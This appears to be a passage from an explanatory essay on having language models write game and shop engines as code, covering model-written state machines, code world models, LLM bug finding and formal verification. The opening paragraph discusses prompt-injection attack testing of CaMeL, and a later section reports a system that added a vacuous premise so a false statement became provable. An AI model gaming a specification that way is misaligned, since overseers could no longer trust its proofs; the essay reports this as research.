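Developers would also struggle to know whether they could safely remove the limits on what the model may do. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the tests of CaMeL. Even if those attacks were a random sample of what it will face, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers choose their attacks, so the true rate could be higher.

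Making a model more accurate does little to reduce its cost or delay. A processor subtracts 40 from a balance in far less than a millionth of a second, whereas a large model performs billions of calculations for each token it writes. Models are getting cheaper, but they can also write code. When the same rule covers ten thousand purchases, it makes more sense for a model to write the rule as code once and for a computer to run that code for each purchase.

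### A state machine written by a model

A stronger model may replace the engine's programmer but leave the engine in place. Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this with fictional characters in *Codified Finite-State Machines for Role-Playing*. A *finite-state machine* is a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them, and game programmers have long used such machines to control enemies. In a simplified Mario game, the states are small, super, fire and miss. A mushroom turns small Mario into super Mario, a flower turns super Mario into fire Mario, and each hit from an enemy moves him back one step.

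Writing such rules by hand for every character takes a long time. Peng and colleagues instead gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the character, and the model listed the important states and wrote the transition function as code. During play, the code stores the current state and determines what follows from each event. A smaller model answers yes-or-no questions that the code cannot settle, such as whether a sentence means that Mario got a mushroom. A wrong answer still puts the character in the wrong state, much as the misjudged riddle opened the gaucho's cell.

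The first test used three simple state machines: Mario, an enemy soldier and a traveller crossing a map. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version received the rules, a starting state and up to ten events, and had to name the final state. Their accuracy fell as the number of events grew. Step-by-step reasoning helped considerably, but it took about 25 times as much computing time as the coded machine, which was always right. The correct answers came from running a state machine, so the code's perfect score was close to guaranteed. The test is good evidence that running rules is more reliable than predicting their outcome, but it gives little evidence of whether a model writes the right rules.

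A second test addresses that question more directly. It covered 5,141 scenes with 83 characters from six fictional works, including *A Game of Thrones*. One model predicted what a character would do next, and another compared the prediction with the original story, scoring it 100 for agreement, 50 for a neutral result and 0 for a contradiction.

| How the system followed the character | GPT-4.1, main characters | Llama 3.2 1B, all characters |
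|---|---|---|
| Written description only | 81.10 | 57.16 |
| Model rewrites the state in prose | 81.23 | Not reported |
| Model keeps a summary of the plot | 81.70 | Not reported |
| Model-written state machine | 82.65 | 62.77 |

The state machine scored highest with both models, and it needed about 30 model passes per turn, compared with 131 when a model rewrote the state in prose. Its lead over the plain description was 5.6 points with the tiny Llama model but only about 1.6 with GPT-4.1. This fits the view that structure mainly helps weak models, but it is not conclusive, because GPT-4.1 had less room to improve, and Peng and colleagues found that the gap persisted across Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

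The machines also leave out much of what a game needs to record. The list of states is fixed for the whole episode, so a character cannot learn a new skill. The next state depends only on the current one and the latest event, which rules out a spell that fails once and then needs time to recover. The machines do not store numerical values either. Peng and colleagues list health points as future work, and a balance of gold would need the same extension.

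### Whole games as code

Board and card games have exact rules, so a model can write more of the engine. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, a model reads a game's rules and some recorded play, then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, carries them out and detects the end of the game. A planning algorithm chooses a move by trying possible continuations in this program. Models that choose moves directly often make illegal ones.

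Other researchers have extended the idea. *Mind-Studio* (2026) has models write runnable versions of Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent updates the world through code, and a video model draws it. This work may not require a large model. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write valid game engines more often.

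The usual test of these engines, which plays random moves and compares the results with those of the real game, can miss important errors. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) confirms on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four that planning with a model-written engine beats asking the model for moves, but it also finds that an engine can pass the random test and still be inadequate for serious play. If a chess engine lacked the *en passant* rule, for example, random games would seldom expose the gap, but a good opponent could exploit it. A shop has similar rare cases, such as the return of one item bought in a discounted bundle.

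### When the model's engine is wrong

An engine written by a model carries the model's errors into its code, as critics can object, but errors in code behave differently from errors in prediction. Suppose a model calculates every sale from scratch and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Over 10,000 sales, about ten customers pay the wrong amount, possibly for ten different reasons, and the shop has to check every sale to find them.

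If the model writes a pricing function that ignores the discount on ropes, the shop overcharges everyone who buys a discounted rope, perhaps hundreds of people. This error may do more harm, but one complaint can expose it. A programmer can then correct the function once, add a test to keep the mistake from returning, and use the event log to find every customer who is owed a refund.

The rope error would not crash the program, so ordinary testing tools might miss it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines such errors, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find these errors, and the simplest worked best. A shop could therefore have one model write the engine and others search it for mistakes before customers use it.

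### The falling cost of proof

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. *Formal verification* goes further by proving that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). That much work made verification impractical for nearly every shop or game.

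Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many unusual inputs to make it crash, and turned each test into a statement about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed check. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* ("Anthropic is developing a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI", 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines.

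Nobody has to read those lines, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is a much stronger validator than the ones in mixed designs, although it too checks only the statement it receives.

The Anthropic proofs also apply to a simplified setting, since they cover programs for RISC-V processors and most people run these libraries on other kinds. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on the more common x86 type, from a project that began only in mid-September. The proof still assumes one specific processor.

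A guarantee against crashes would not ensure that a shop's prices are right. Category Labs, which builds blockchain software, proved that every transaction the system accepts can pay its fee, which is closer to what a shop needs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* puts the manual work at four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of it. If the time needed is proportional to the amount of work, the remaining 5% would take a person about one working day.

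Most of that day would go into deciding what to prove, which has become the harder part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how a model can get this wrong. Researchers asked a system to formalise the false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and the false statement becomes provable.

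An engine can have the same problem. For example, a proof that no balance falls below zero would not rule out the unexplained 50 gold. The developer also has to state where gold may come from, and a person should read that requirement even if no one reads the proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a proof about a model's own translation of a program may not apply to the original program. On one benchmark, models' descriptions of real systems scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

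Software underneath the proved code can fail too. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a tester attacked a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, a language for proofs. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026).

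If proofs became easier to produce, an engine could eventually gain new rules during play. When a player first asks to open a bakery, a model could write the rules for bakeries as code, and the game could accept them only with a proof that they create no gold without a recorded source. The model would still have to make choices that the proof doesn't cover, such as the price of bread.
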